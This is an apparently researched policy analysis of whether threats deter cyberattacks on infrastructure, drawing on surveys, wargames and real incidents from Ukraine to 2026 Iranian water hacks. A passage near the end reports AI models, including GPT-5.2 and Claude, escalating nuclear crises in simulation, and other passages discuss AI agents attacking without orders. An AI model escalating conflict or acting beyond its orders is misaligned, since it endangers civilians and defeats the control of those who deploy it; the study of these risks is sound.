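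This is dangerous if an attacker plants evidence against a country Americans already dislike. In Baliga and colleagues' model, a careful government may suspect some states more than others, but the public may do so without weighing the evidence. In Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), Shandler cites a reported cyberattack on a Florida water plant that turned out to be an employee's mistake. He warns that public reactions can have serious political consequences even when nobody knows who was responsible.

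An attacker can also simply deny what it did. Russia did this in 2014, when it denied that its forces were helping separatists in eastern Ukraine despite overwhelming evidence. Bloch and McManus (2024), in *Denying the Obvious*, ran three experiments to find out whether such denials reduce pressure to escalate. They measured support for four responses, from verbal condemnation to war, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100. The *Appendix to Denying the Obvious* gives these results:

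| Experiment | Respondents | Average score | Effect of denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 954 | 55 | About 14 points lower |
| 2 | 477 | 53 | About 20 points lower |
| 3 | 492 | 66 | About 3 points lower, only weakly significant |

Denial worked mainly by making people less certain who was responsible, although they also felt less insulted and less worried about their country's reputation. In the third experiment, respondents were already more certain who was responsible, which may be why denial had so little effect. The score combines mild and severe responses, so a drop of 14 points does not mean that 14 percent fewer people wanted airstrikes. But when Bloch and McManus gave more weight to the severe responses, the large effects in the first two experiments remained.

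*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets read about an attack in Somalia that killed or injured four American soldiers and eight civilians. The scenario varied in whether it was a cyberattack or an armed attack, and whether the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran or insurgents with no stated sponsor. Cadets then chose one response, such as an armed attack, a cyberattack, sanctions or nothing.

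Sukin and Hedgecock found that deniable attacks made cadets more likely to choose an escalatory response, but the responses were less intense. The first result may be partly due to how Sukin and Hedgecock defined escalation, which included bombing in response to a cyberattack and striking Iran in response to an attack by insurgents. If the Iranian army had attacked openly with conventional weapons, a response could not escalate in either of these ways. The second result fits Bloch and McManus's finding that denial leads to milder responses.

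Of the 245 cadets who read the version with unsponsored insurgents, 58 percent thought a state was behind the group. Forty-four named Iran, 29 China and 20 Russia, although the story gave no evidence against any of the three. The cadets had training in cyber operations and escalation, so suspicion based on reputation is not limited to uninformed voters.

### Nuclear threats and nuclear use

Another survey experiment tested Sagan's commitment trap, the idea that a president who hints at nuclear retaliation will feel bound to carry it out. In the experiment, 1,001 American adults read invented social media posts by a "President Smith", who either made no threat, warned that "all military options" were on the table or explicitly threatened nuclear retaliation. In the scenario, North Korea then launched a chemical attack on the Japanese island of Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and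 650 American troops, and Smith responded with either nuclear or conventional force.

When Smith responded conventionally, respondents approved of him about as much after the vague threat as after no threat, but significantly less after the explicit nuclear threat. After the vague threat, they also approved of him less if he responded with nuclear weapons than if he responded conventionally. Neither threat made respondents more likely to favour using nuclear weapons. In a smaller follow-up with 151 people, respondents thought nuclear use about equally likely after either threat, so they probably understood that the vague threat hinted at nuclear use.

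These results are evidence against the idea that vague threats, including the American declarations that might cover a cyberattack, trap a president into carrying them out. They also weaken the case for making such threats, because a threat that a president can drop without angering voters gains little credibility from public opinion. However, the experiment measured only public approval, and a president might still feel trapped by concern for allies or by a mistaken belief that voters would be angry. The conventional response in Smith's experiment was still military, so the results don't show how voters would treat a president who made a vague threat and then did nothing.

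Americans dislike nuclear weapons for reasons beyond the deaths they cause. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports a January 2023 survey experiment in which 1,046 American adults judged military strikes that varied in civilian deaths, effectiveness and weapon. Expected deaths influenced their judgments most, but when deaths and effectiveness were equal, respondents preferred cyberattacks, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. They often supported a deadlier or less effective strike if it used a weapon they found more acceptable. Allison and colleagues did not ask how to respond to a cyberattack, but the ranking fits the view that threats of cyber or conventional retaliation are more credible than nuclear threats.

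Public opposition to using nuclear weapons can weaken. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which psychological biases increased support for nuclear strikes, especially among people with strongly punitive attitudes. Even opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as expected American troop deaths rose. Attitudes also differ between countries. *Testing the Firebreak* found that many people in India and Pakistan were willing to introduce nuclear weapons into a conflict between the two countries. Kreps and Schneider's expectation that Americans would oppose nuclear retaliation is therefore reasonable for a limited blackout, but much less certain for an attack that kills thousands during a war.

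### From survey answers to credible threats

A nuclear threat could be credible without widespread public support, contrary to what Kreps and Schneider argue, because an American president can order a nuclear strike without asking the public or Congress. An attacker has to judge what the president would do, and public opinion is only one influence on that decision. Leaders sometimes use force without majority support, so 42 percent support for airstrikes would not necessarily reassure an attacker.

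Public opinion probably matters more for a conventional response than for a nuclear one. Kreps and Das point out that identifying the attacker would take time, during which leaders could gauge the public mood. Leaders could also change it, since the 6-point effect of bipartisan agreement suggests that a president who persuaded the opposition to accept the evidence could gain some support for airstrikes. A decision about nuclear weapons during a war might leave no time to gauge or change public opinion.

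People may also answer differently after a real attack. Respondents read a short story in which nobody they know dies and they bear no responsibility for the consequences. Real deaths could make them angrier, but the prospect of a real war could make them more cautious. In Shandler and colleagues' experiment, the control group saw no news report but supported retaliation as strongly as people who saw a report of a lethal attack. A follow-up with 737 people found that they had pictured an attack with many casualties. A poll that asks about "a major cyberattack" may therefore partly measure what each person imagines.

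The SolarWinds hack, discovered in 2020, gives some idea of how the public reacts to a real attack that kills nobody. Hackers, whom the United States linked to Russia, had spied on government agencies through the company's software. In a poll reported in The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, half of women supported sanctions, 27 percent a cyberattack and 13 percent a physical response. Only 48 percent of all respondents had seen "some" or "a lot" of news about the hack, whereas everyone in a survey experiment reads about the attack. The public may therefore demand retaliation for stolen information or scattered disruptions even less than the experiments suggest.

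None of these experiments on cyberattacks involves an attack carried out by AI, so they don't show whether voters would accept a government's excuse that it had lost control of an AI agent. The denials that Bloch and McManus studied worked mainly by creating doubt about who was responsible. If a government said it had lost control of its agent, the public would know whose agent it was and would have to decide how much to blame that government. Researchers could test this by describing the same deadly blackout to all participants and telling only half of them that the AI had acted without orders.

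## Wargames that test threats and escalation

In a wargame, people play governments in a crisis. In many games, players must deal with a rival's response, whereas survey respondents can call for airstrikes without facing retaliation. Researchers can turn a wargame into an experiment by running it many times, randomly varying one feature, and comparing what players do.

Games can also help show whether a threat prevented an attack, which is normally hard to tell because a prevented attack looks the same as one nobody planned. Tantalus, an online game from Sandia National Laboratories and the University of California, Berkeley, records what players intend to do before anyone threatens them. This makes it the most direct test of whether threats prevent cyberattacks.

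### How Tantalus makes a successful threat visible

Sandia Lab News' *Researchers develop tantalizing method to study cyberdeterrence* describes a game in which three players each lead an invented country and try to build up its mining, infrastructure and manufacturing. The game lasts 12 to 18 rounds, each with four phases. In the planning phase, every player chooses an action, such as investing at home or attacking a rival by hacking, conventional force or nuclear weapons. In the threat phase, players can warn one another against taking certain actions. In the revision phase, players who planned something a rival warned against can change their minds. In the execution phase, everyone's final choices take effect.

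Suppose Green plans to hack Purple's factories. Purple doesn't know this, but warns Green that it will answer any attack on its manufacturing with a nuclear strike. If Green then decides to invest in its own mines instead, the game's record shows both the planned attack and the change of plan. The record would also show if Green had meant to invest in its mines all along, in which case there was no attack to deter.

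Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred*, report on 394 games with 1,090 players. Players were as likely to back down from a planned cyberattack as from a planned conventional attack. Threats to retaliate by hacking changed fewer plans than nuclear threats did. But players issued threats far less often when they faced a possible cyberattack than a possible conventional attack. Booth and Reddie think players had resigned themselves to being hacked, and conclude that states may be neglecting a tool that works.

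These results count against the view that cyberattacks are by nature impossible to deter. They are less useful for judging how much a government could rely on a threat, because Booth and Reddie do not report how often threats stopped either kind of attack. They also do not report separately how well nuclear threats worked against cyberattacks.

Some players may also have changed their plans simply because they had a second chance to think. Only players whose plans matched a threat could revise them, so there was no comparison group of unthreatened players who could do the same. This could make threats look more effective than they were, though the bias would probably be about the same for cyber and conventional attacks.

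A more serious problem is that players chose when to make threats. If they threatened retaliation for cyberattacks only when they thought the threat would work, threatening more often would probably lower the success rate. Such threats, which Booth and Reddie think states are neglecting, may therefore be less effective than they appear.

### Rules that make threats easier to believe

*Tracing House Advisory Committee Meeting* describes a game plan that Letchford, Booth and colleagues (2021) presented to their advisers. The designers needed players to plan attacks so that there would be something to deter. They therefore gave each player personal goals that would be hard to reach without hurting a rival. Rivals would know these goals and could guess which attacks to expect. The game would offer partly written threats for players to send privately, with no chat for making informal ones.

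These rules make the data easy to analyse but remove some of the usual difficulties of deterrence. An attacker in the game always receives the warning and knows which action it covers, whereas governments have kept their warnings about cyberattacks vague. The released game differs from the plan, most obviously by including nuclear weapons, so other details may have changed too.

The reward for retaliating probably matters more. According to *Understanding Deterrence in Cyber Space*, a 2022 Nuclear Science and Security Consortium poster about the game, players had to spend resources to make a threat. If the rival attacked anyway, the player who had made the threat received a reward for counterattacking. The designers used this mechanism to represent reputation and sanctions, but it also gave players a reason to carry out their threats, which gave rivals a reason to believe them.

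A president would get no such reward for carrying out a nuclear threat over a blackout, so Tantalus cannot resolve Perkovich's doubt that a president would do so. The success of nuclear threats in the game suggests only that more destructive threats deter better when players believe them.

Tantalus also offers some support for making threats outside cyberspace. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) reported preliminary results suggesting that players were less likely to make a threat if it might reveal a cyber capability. Threats of airstrikes largely avoid this drawback.

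### When teams could hack an enemy's nuclear command

Tantalus tested whether threats stop attacks, while *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, tested what governments do when hackers could disable nuclear forces. Its game had 580 players in 115 teams of four to six. Each team acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which was in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear power, "Other State".

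Teams faced two crises. In the milder one, Other State stirred up an uprising in the disputed region, claimed the region as its own and said it would protect its territory by any means, "including the nuclear option". In the severe one, Other State invaded Our State and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

The researchers randomly gave some teams an exploit, meaning a hidden way into Other State's nuclear command system that would probably stop it from launching nuclear weapons for a time. They told some teams that Other State had the same kind of access to theirs. This produced four conditions:

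| What the team had | On nuclear alert, milder crisis | Used the exploit, milder crisis | Used the exploit, severe crisis | Used nuclear weapons, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and weakness | 38% | About half the exploit-only rate | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | None to use | None to use | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None to use | None to use | 0% |

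No team used nuclear weapons in the milder crisis. In the severe one, 81 percent of all teams put their nuclear forces on alert, including almost 90 percent of those with an exploit. Teams with only a weakness were the least likely to do so.

These percentages come from a small number of teams. If the conditions had about equal numbers of teams, about nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all nine had an exploit. If the exploit had made no difference, the chance that all nine would have had one was about one in 500. The difference in alerts during the milder crisis is much weaker evidence, because a gap of about 12 percentage points could easily be chance with so few teams.

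### Why confidence was more dangerous than fear

In the game, a weakness mostly made teams cautious. Among players whose team had only a weakness, 60 percent said it had led to more nuclear restraint in the milder crisis, and 48 percent said so in the severe one. Some explained that they did not know whether their own weapons would work. Many strategists had expected the opposite, fearing that a government that thought it might lose control of its nuclear weapons would use them early.

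The researchers had described the exploit in nearly the same words as the weakness, so it was just as uncertain. They had told teams that its effect would last for an unknown time and that the access might disappear. Players took this uncertainty seriously when they were the potential victims but tended to dismiss it when they were the attackers. In the severe crisis, just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans, although nothing in the game suggested that they had one.

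Confidence in the exploit also encouraged other attacks. In the severe crisis, 43 teams wrote about a counterforce campaign, an attempt to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on hacking, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes or special forces, and four did not plan to use it. The researchers did not break these numbers down by condition, but they found that teams with an exploit and no weakness were more likely to choose air or naval strikes on nuclear forces. One such team planned to disable the enemy's nuclear command, bomb its nuclear weapons and then force it to surrender.

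Many teams with a weakness tried to make sure they could still retaliate by letting lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons or by automating the launch. The researchers don't report how often teams made these choices. In the milder crisis, one team with both an exploit and a weakness authorized commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful hack of its command system, and planned to tell Other State it had done so. Several teams saw such arrangements as a way to deter the hack. These arrangements may be easier to believe than a president's promise, but they carry the risk of mistaken launches that Acton described.

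The results suggest that threats meant to protect nuclear command, such as those in Russia's doctrine and the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, may not deter attacks on it. In the severe crisis, more than 80 percent of the teams with an exploit used it against the nuclear command of an enemy that had already mentioned its nuclear weapons. Many players considered hacking less escalatory than other options because it was covert.

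However, Other State had threatened nuclear use over territory, not hacking, and a specific warning against hacking might have worked better. In the milder crisis, more than half of the teams with an exploit did not use it. Many were saving it for later, but many others feared nuclear retaliation, which is some sign of deterrence. The game suggests that a nuclear threat restrains hackers better before an invasion than after one.

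The researchers made the exploit stronger than a real one would probably be, so that finding no effect would be informative. Since they did find an effect, the design probably exaggerates how much a real exploit would embolden a government. Other State's moves also followed a script instead of being chosen by a live opponent, and teams that attacked its nuclear command never faced its response. Teams might have had less faith in the exploit after seeing it fail once.

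### Officials who did not respond to cyberattacks

American officials were much more reluctant than these teams to use cyber weapons. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* covers six games that the Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016 for 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. The opponent and the severity of the crisis changed from game to game. In five of the six, players launched cyberattacks only after destructive conventional strikes. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to hack the enemy, and often said that a cyberattack could lead to nuclear war.

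How the officials responded to being hacked matters more for deterrence. In all six games, the enemy carried out large cyberattacks, some with what Schneider calls "nuclear effects in allied countries". The officials, who played the "blue" teams, never chose to respond to these attacks. "This is cyber," one player said, "it's different psychologically." The organizers had told the teams who was responsible, so doubt about the attacker cannot explain their restraint.

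Schneider suggests that a country as strong as the United States may feel able to absorb a cyberattack without retaliating. A cyberattack also may not provoke the same instinctive reaction as a bomb. The surveys by Kreps and Schneider found a similar difference among the public. An adversary that learned officials had repeatedly failed to respond, even when they knew who had attacked them, would have good reason to doubt American threats.

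The games predate the Pentagon's 2018 warning about attacks on infrastructure, though. One of them also shows how much depends on the leader. Its blue team leader chose to "escalate to dominate", launching early cyberattacks on military and domestic targets and then a large conventional offensive. An adversary cannot assume that every president will be as cautious as the officials in the other five games.

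*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding and Dickson, 2025) describes three more recent games, run by CSIS for US policymakers, that dealt with a deadly cyberattack on the United States. In the scenarios involving China and Russia, players did not retaliate quickly because they were not certain who had attacked. One said they wanted to impose costs without escalating but were "not sure who to impose costs against". Another described the need to "hurry up and wait" while investigators worked.

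Harding and Dickson conclude that policymakers have no coherent framework for cyber conflict. This makes retaliation less predictable, which may worry a cautious attacker. But the players sought more time and better evidence, which suggests that an attacker could expect a delay in which to deny responsibility or create more problems for the victim.

### Hacking as a way to avoid force

A government that wants to respond to an attack without starting a war can also hack the attacker. In the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation* (2019), Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano tested how this option affects a crisis. They asked 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel to plan a response for one of two invented nuclear powers. They varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether respondents could use cyber operations. Those who could tended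 not to choose military force.

Jensen and David Banks had reported similar restraint in The Monkey Cage (2018). Military officers and students played China and the United States in a dispute in the South China Sea and often tried to calm it. In a follow-up survey of 800 people, 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent chose offensive cyber operations. The preference for restraint was weaker in a later survey about conflicts within a country. Respondents representing authoritarian governments chose to escalate through cyberspace 35 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those representing democracies.

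Like the record of restraint that the Lonergans describe, these studies suggest that the risk of war is low, but they give little reason to think that threats of military retaliation are credible. An attacker could still expect to be hacked in return, though Tantalus suggests that threats of cyber retaliation deter less than nuclear threats.

The option to hack back may matter less in a serious crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises* identifies high stakes, time pressure and a real chance of war as the core features of a crisis, and argues that findings that cyber operations have a calming effect have very limited relevance under those conditions. This is a fair objection to a survey that people complete alone at home, but it is weaker against the Naval War College games, in which officials facing an escalating crisis also refrained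 from responding to cyberattacks.

### A survey and a game with different answers

A game called SIGNAL, which came before Tantalus, allows a direct comparison between surveys and games. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) used it to study smaller nuclear weapons, which Elbridge Colby and others consider a more believable threat. Three players led invented countries, two of which had nuclear weapons. In 209 games, the nuclear-armed countries had only high-yield weapons. In another 216, they also had precise low-yield weapons and weapons that disable electronics.

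Reddie and Goldblum also gave survey respondents similar scenarios, including one about cyber operations. The smaller nuclear weapons significantly increased the likelihood of escalation in the survey, but the effect was weaker in the game. *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023) reports no statistically significant difference in nuclear use between the two sets of games. In both the survey and the game, people used smaller nuclear weapons in place of larger ones.

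SIGNAL shows that people may behave differently when they have an opponent and something to lose. This is a reason not to treat the surveys on retaliation for cyberattacks as predictions, even if their questions are exactly right. The lack of a significant difference in SIGNAL does not establish that smaller weapons are safe, because the game could have missed a real difference.

Games can also mislead. Reddie and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism, keeping players engaged and producing data that researchers can analyse. While working on SIGNAL, they found that players treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although the map had no such labels. Real country names would have strengthened these associations, but leaving them out also leaves out the alliances, history and laws that influence a real decision. Reinhardt and colleagues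 list how to validate a wargame as an open question.

### Why Tantalus is more favourable to deterrence

Tantalus and the Naval War College games measure different decisions, so their results conflict less than they first appear to. Tantalus players rarely threatened to retaliate for cyberattacks, but when they did, attackers often took the threats as seriously as threats to retaliate for conventional attacks. In the Naval War College games, officials who were attacked did not retaliate. The remaining disagreement is about whether attackers would believe threats of retaliation for cyberattacks if a government made them more often.

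The difference in stakes probably explains much of the difference in results. A Tantalus player who ignores a threat may lose the game, and one who carries out a threat receives a benefit. Officials in a government game also lose nothing real, but their job is to imagine a war that could kill millions, and many said they feared one. Retaliation therefore looks easier to a Tantalus player than it would to a real cabinet. Backing down is also easier for a Tantalus attacker, who gives up a few points rather than a cyberattack that might decide a war.

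The evidence on attribution is more mixed. Tantalus hides the identity of some attackers for several rounds and then reveals it, so an attacker can expect the victim to find out eventually. This favours deterrence more than the CSIS scenarios, in which players could not be sure whom to punish. But the Naval War College players knew immediately who had attacked them and still did not respond. Better attribution would therefore remove one obstacle to retaliation but would not make it likely.

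Repeated rounds also make threats more effective, because a player who carries out a threat in round four is easier to believe in round five. The number of rounds is random, so players cannot safely ignore a threat by assuming the game will end before anyone can retaliate. Governments have no comparable record of answering cyberattacks on power grids with force, and their threats would not be truly tested until an attack killed thousands.

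The players also differed, since anyone could play Tantalus online, whereas the government games used people who advise or make decisions for a living. Reddie and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how much this matters. Officials may be more cautious because they know how military plans go wrong, or because they decide in groups, while Tantalus players decide alone. One player in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the team for wanting to use nuclear weapons.

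Researchers could find out which of these differences matters most by changing one at a time. For example, they could run Tantalus with officials as players, without the reward for retaliation, or with some attackers never revealed. Until then, the safest reading is that threats can deter cyberattacks when attackers expect to be identified and retaliated against, though the government games give reason to doubt that real attackers would expect retaliation.

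### Testing an attack run by AI

None of these games was designed to test an attack in which AI carries out most of the steps. In the simplest experiment, all players would face the same blackout, but only some would learn that AI agents had caused it. Most official threats depend on an attack's effects, so if the two groups retaliated very differently, players would not be following the logic of those threats.

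In Tantalus, the person who receives a threat can always cancel the attack, but a government that has released an AI agent into a foreign network might not be able to. A more useful version would let players choose how much freedom to give their agents, with more freedom making an attack stronger but harder to recall. Researchers could then see whether threats made players supervise their agents more closely. The models suggest this would be harder to achieve than stopping a deliberate attack.

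The game would also need accidents. The plan by Letchford and colleagues included background attacks that no player had launched, to make real attacks harder to spot. Researchers could attribute some of these to runaway agents belonging to a player who never ordered an attack. That player could admit the accident, deny it or stay silent, while a player who had ordered an attack could falsely call it an accident. Researchers would record how often victims believed each story and how often they retaliated against a player who had told the truth.

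The pace of AI-enabled attacks is harder to reproduce. Tantalus players choose one action per round, but AI agents could make hundreds of small intrusions while a cabinet is still discussing the first. A realistic game would let attackers spread the damage over many targets and give defenders imperfect evidence about which attacks were connected. It should also include criminals and proxies. Letchford and colleagues left out proxies because these groups did not matter for the original research question, but AI may make them more capable.

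In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, teams were overconfident in a hacking tool that they knew only from a short description. Researchers could test whether teams would trust an AI agent even more and attack sooner, and whether first seeing it fail in practice would make them more careful.

AI models can also replace human players, which makes it easy to run a game many times. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models including GPT-5.2 and Claude played opponents in simulated nuclear crises. The other side de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level moves, and further escalation was more common. The few threats that worked came from models that had already shown they would follow through.

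These results are not directly comparable with those of Tantalus, which measures whether a warning stops an attack before it begins, because the models were often already in a severe confrontation. Models also may not behave like the leaders they imitate. The experiment is most relevant to governments that might let AI advise them on retaliation or choose responses during a crisis. If both sides relied on models like these, a nuclear threat meant to end a series of cyberattacks could provoke another in return.

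## How states have responded to real attacks on infrastructure

In the Naval War College games, officials knew who had hacked their country and still did not respond. Real governments usually respond, almost always with accusations, sanctions or criminal charges. A few have bombed hackers, but only when they were already fighting them.

| Attack | Physical effect | Who was blamed, and when | Response | What followed | Already at war? |
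|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 users without power for hours | Russia, by Ukraine within days | EU sanctions and US charges in 2020 | Second grid attack a year later | Yes, in eastern Ukraine |
| Kyiv transmission station, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv without power for about an hour | Russia, by Ukraine within weeks | Same sanctions and charges | NotPetya in 2017, more grid attacks in 2022 | Yes |
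| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Main East Coast fuel pipeline shut for five days | DarkSide, a criminal gang, after three days | Recovery of much of the ransom, warning to Russia | Gang apparently returned under a new name | No |
| Volt Typhoon, made public May 2023 | None known | China, up to five years after the first break-ins | Warnings, removal of malware | Hackers began rebuilding their network | No |
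| US water controllers, November 2023 | One pumping station run by hand | Iran's Revolutionary Guards, within about a week | Sanctions on six officials | More attacks on controllers | Not between the US and Iran |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Damaged controllers, no loss of power or heat | Russia, after about two weeks | Public blame by Poland, Britain and the EU | Unclear | Not between Russia and Poland |
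| US water systems, July 2026 | Plants offline, changes in water pressure | Iran suspected within days, not formally blamed | Emergency advice to utilities | Suspected attacks on refrigeration and ships | Yes |

### Ukraine and Poland

In the 2015 attack, hackers took over the computers of control-room staff at three Ukrainian power companies and opened circuit breakers while the operators watched. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. A year later, malware opened breakers automatically at a station outside Kyiv. Researchers at Dragos concluded that the hackers had also tried to disable the devices that protect equipment, so that restoring power might have wrecked the equipment. That attempt failed, apparently because of a mistake in the malware.

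Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days of the first blackout. The EU did not sanction the responsible unit of Russian military intelligence, the GRU, until July 2020, and US prosecutors charged six of its officers that October. By then the unit had attacked the grid again and released NotPetya. Penalties that came almost five years after the first blackout and kept a few officers from traveling abroad are unlikely to have changed Russia's plans.

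The blackouts are a poor test of military threats, though, because nobody had threatened Russia with force over Ukraine's grid. Russia had already seized Crimea and was fighting in eastern Ukraine, so it had little reason to expect that cutting power in Kyiv for an hour would make the war more dangerous for it.

Poland is a better test because it was covered by NATO's warning that a cyberattack could lead the alliance to invoke Article 5. On December 29, 2025, hackers attacked about 30 wind and solar sites and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. They damaged controllers beyond repair and cut the operators' remote connection to the sites, but electricity and heat kept flowing. About two weeks later, Prime Minister Donald Tusk blamed groups linked to the Russian services. The allies did not invoke Article 5.

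The hackers had attacked a NATO member's heating in midwinter, so the alliance's threat had not deterred them. They may have expected little damage, or judged that the allies would not fight over a blackout. Investigators also disagreed about which Russian agency was responsible. The security company ESET suspected the GRU's hackers, while Poland's national response team pointed to a group that others connect with the FSB. The British and EU governments also blamed the FSB. The disagreement hardly matters for sanctions against Russia, but a government that bombed the hackers' headquarters might have destroyed the wrong agency's building.

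### Colonial Pipeline and a red line for criminals

DarkSide encrypted Colonial's business computers, and the company itself shut down the pipeline as a precaution. The pipeline normally carried about 45 percent of the fuel used on the East Coast. The FBI named the gang three days later, and the Justice Department recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins that Colonial had paid. DarkSide said publicly that it wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society.

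President Joe Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that it had some responsibility to act against criminals on its territory. At a summit in Geneva that June, he gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that should be off limits. The list set an unusually clear red line, though Biden hinted at a cyber response rather than a military one.

In June 2021, President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors that he said should be off limits to attack. About three months later, a gang called BlackMatter attacked a grain cooperative in Iowa, although food and agriculture were on the list. US agencies thought BlackMatter might be a new name for DarkSide, the gang blamed for the Colonial Pipeline attack that May. In January 2022, Russia arrested members of another gang, REvil, and a US official said that one of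 them had carried out the Colonial attack. Diplomatic pressure may have helped bring about the arrests, but Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and the cooperation ended.

### Iran before the 2026 war

In November 2023, hackers calling themselves CyberAv3ngers broke into Israeli-made controllers, many still using default passwords, at US water utilities. In Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, staff had to run a pumping station by hand. US agencies blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards within about a week and later counted at least 75 compromised devices.

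On February 2, 2024, the Treasury sanctioned six officials of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for hacking water utilities. On the same day, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets linked to the Guards and allied militias in Iraq and Syria, because a drone had killed three American soldiers in Jordan. The deaths are the obvious reason for the harsher response to the drone attack. An Iranian planner could reasonably have concluded that hacking water utilities would not bring military retaliation as long as nobody died.

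Iran's other victims also avoided force. In April 2020 hackers tried to tamper with Israeli water facilities, and Israel reportedly responded by hacking the computers of an Iranian port. In 2022 Albania cut diplomatic ties with Iran after hackers disrupted its government services. Hurel and Mott describe it as the first country to cut ties over a cyberattack. Albania also considered invoking NATO's Article 5 but decided against it. Iranian hackers attacked again within days of the break, and US agencies thought they were probably retaliating for the public blame and the broken ties, so even a mild punishment can lead to another attack.

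Hurel and Mott also discuss Predatory Sparrow, a hacking group linked to Israel that has disrupted Iranian petrol stations and steel companies since 2021. The group publicized its attacks, so Iran had a suspect, but Iran is not known to have responded to any of them with missiles.

### Water systems during the war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. On April 7, the FBI and six other federal bodies warned in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that Iranian-affiliated hackers were disrupting industrial controllers across US infrastructure. They updated the advisory on July 22, and four days later the first Minnesota towns began to report trouble.

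Hackers disrupted controls in more than 30 Minnesota communities, and utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). The harm stayed small largely because of simple equipment. Stengle and Tucker (2026) reported in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* that a water tower kept one town supplied after its plant went down. Staff elsewhere worked around the attacks by hand. Maple Plain declared a state of emergency but soon found that the immediate danger had passed, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*.

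Within days, US intelligence agencies judged that Iran was probably responsible (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities*, 2026). The security company Tenable found that the pattern resembled earlier attacks by CyberAv3ngers (Washington Examiner, *Officials say Iran was likely behind cyberattack targeting Minnesota water systems*, 2026). Volz and Londoño wrote that someone might have been posing as Iran to raise tensions, though former intelligence officials thought this unlikely (*US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems*, 2026).

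President Trump rejected the agencies' view on July 31. "I think I blame it on Minnesota," he said, calling the state's officials "grossly incompetent" (Insurance Journal's *Trump Blames Minnesota Cyberattack on Governor, Not Iran* (2026)). Trump had been feuding with those officials, so the remark may have had little to do with Iran. It still shows that good intelligence does not guarantee attribution, because a president who doesn't want to retaliate, or has another quarrel to pursue, can reject the evidence.

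The United States first responded defensively, with its cybersecurity agency, CISA, urging utilities to take exposed systems offline (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*). In August, prosecutors charged 17 members of an Iranian company with breaking into universities, companies and government agencies (ABC News, 2026, *17 Iranians charged in US cyber theft campaign, federal prosecutors say*). The Treasury then sanctioned at least six men whom it accused of hacking for Iran's intelligence ministry. The US government did not announce either measure as punishment for the water attacks. *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack* (Greig, 2026) describes the sanctions as part of a wider package meant to pressure Iran while the United States tried to reopen the Strait of Hormuz.

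The attacks continued, and suspected Iranian hackers also disrupted refrigeration at stores on US military bases. Sabin reported in December that Iranian-aligned groups had become less vocal about their operations, which removes one of the easier ways to tell who was responsible.

It is also uncertain whether Iran's leaders ordered the water attacks. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* suggests that middle-ranking operators may have acted alone, or that one faction wanted to spoil negotiations. American strikes had killed many of Iran's leaders and damaged its communications, and Iran had responded by giving lower levels more freedom to act. If the attacks were unauthorized, the strikes had weakened the leaders' ability to restrain their own hackers, and threatening those leaders would deter less even if they believed the threat.

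### Volt Typhoon

Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft named Volt Typhoon, broke into American communications, energy, transport and water companies. Microsoft and the governments of five allied countries exposed the group in May 2023. In February 2024, CISA and its partners reported that the hackers had kept access to some victims for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers' main aim was to prepare to disrupt services during a major crisis or war, rather than to spy. China denied involvement.

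The US government's best-known countermeasure was to remove the group's malware from hundreds of home and office routers, with a court's permission. Researchers later saw the hackers rebuilding their network of infected routers. Hurel and Mott find that governments have mostly responded to pre-positioning by naming the hackers, issuing warnings and repairing networks. They doubt that this changes a state's behaviour, because hackers who lose one way in look for another. Naming the hackers can even embolden them, and it becomes less effective each time a government does it.

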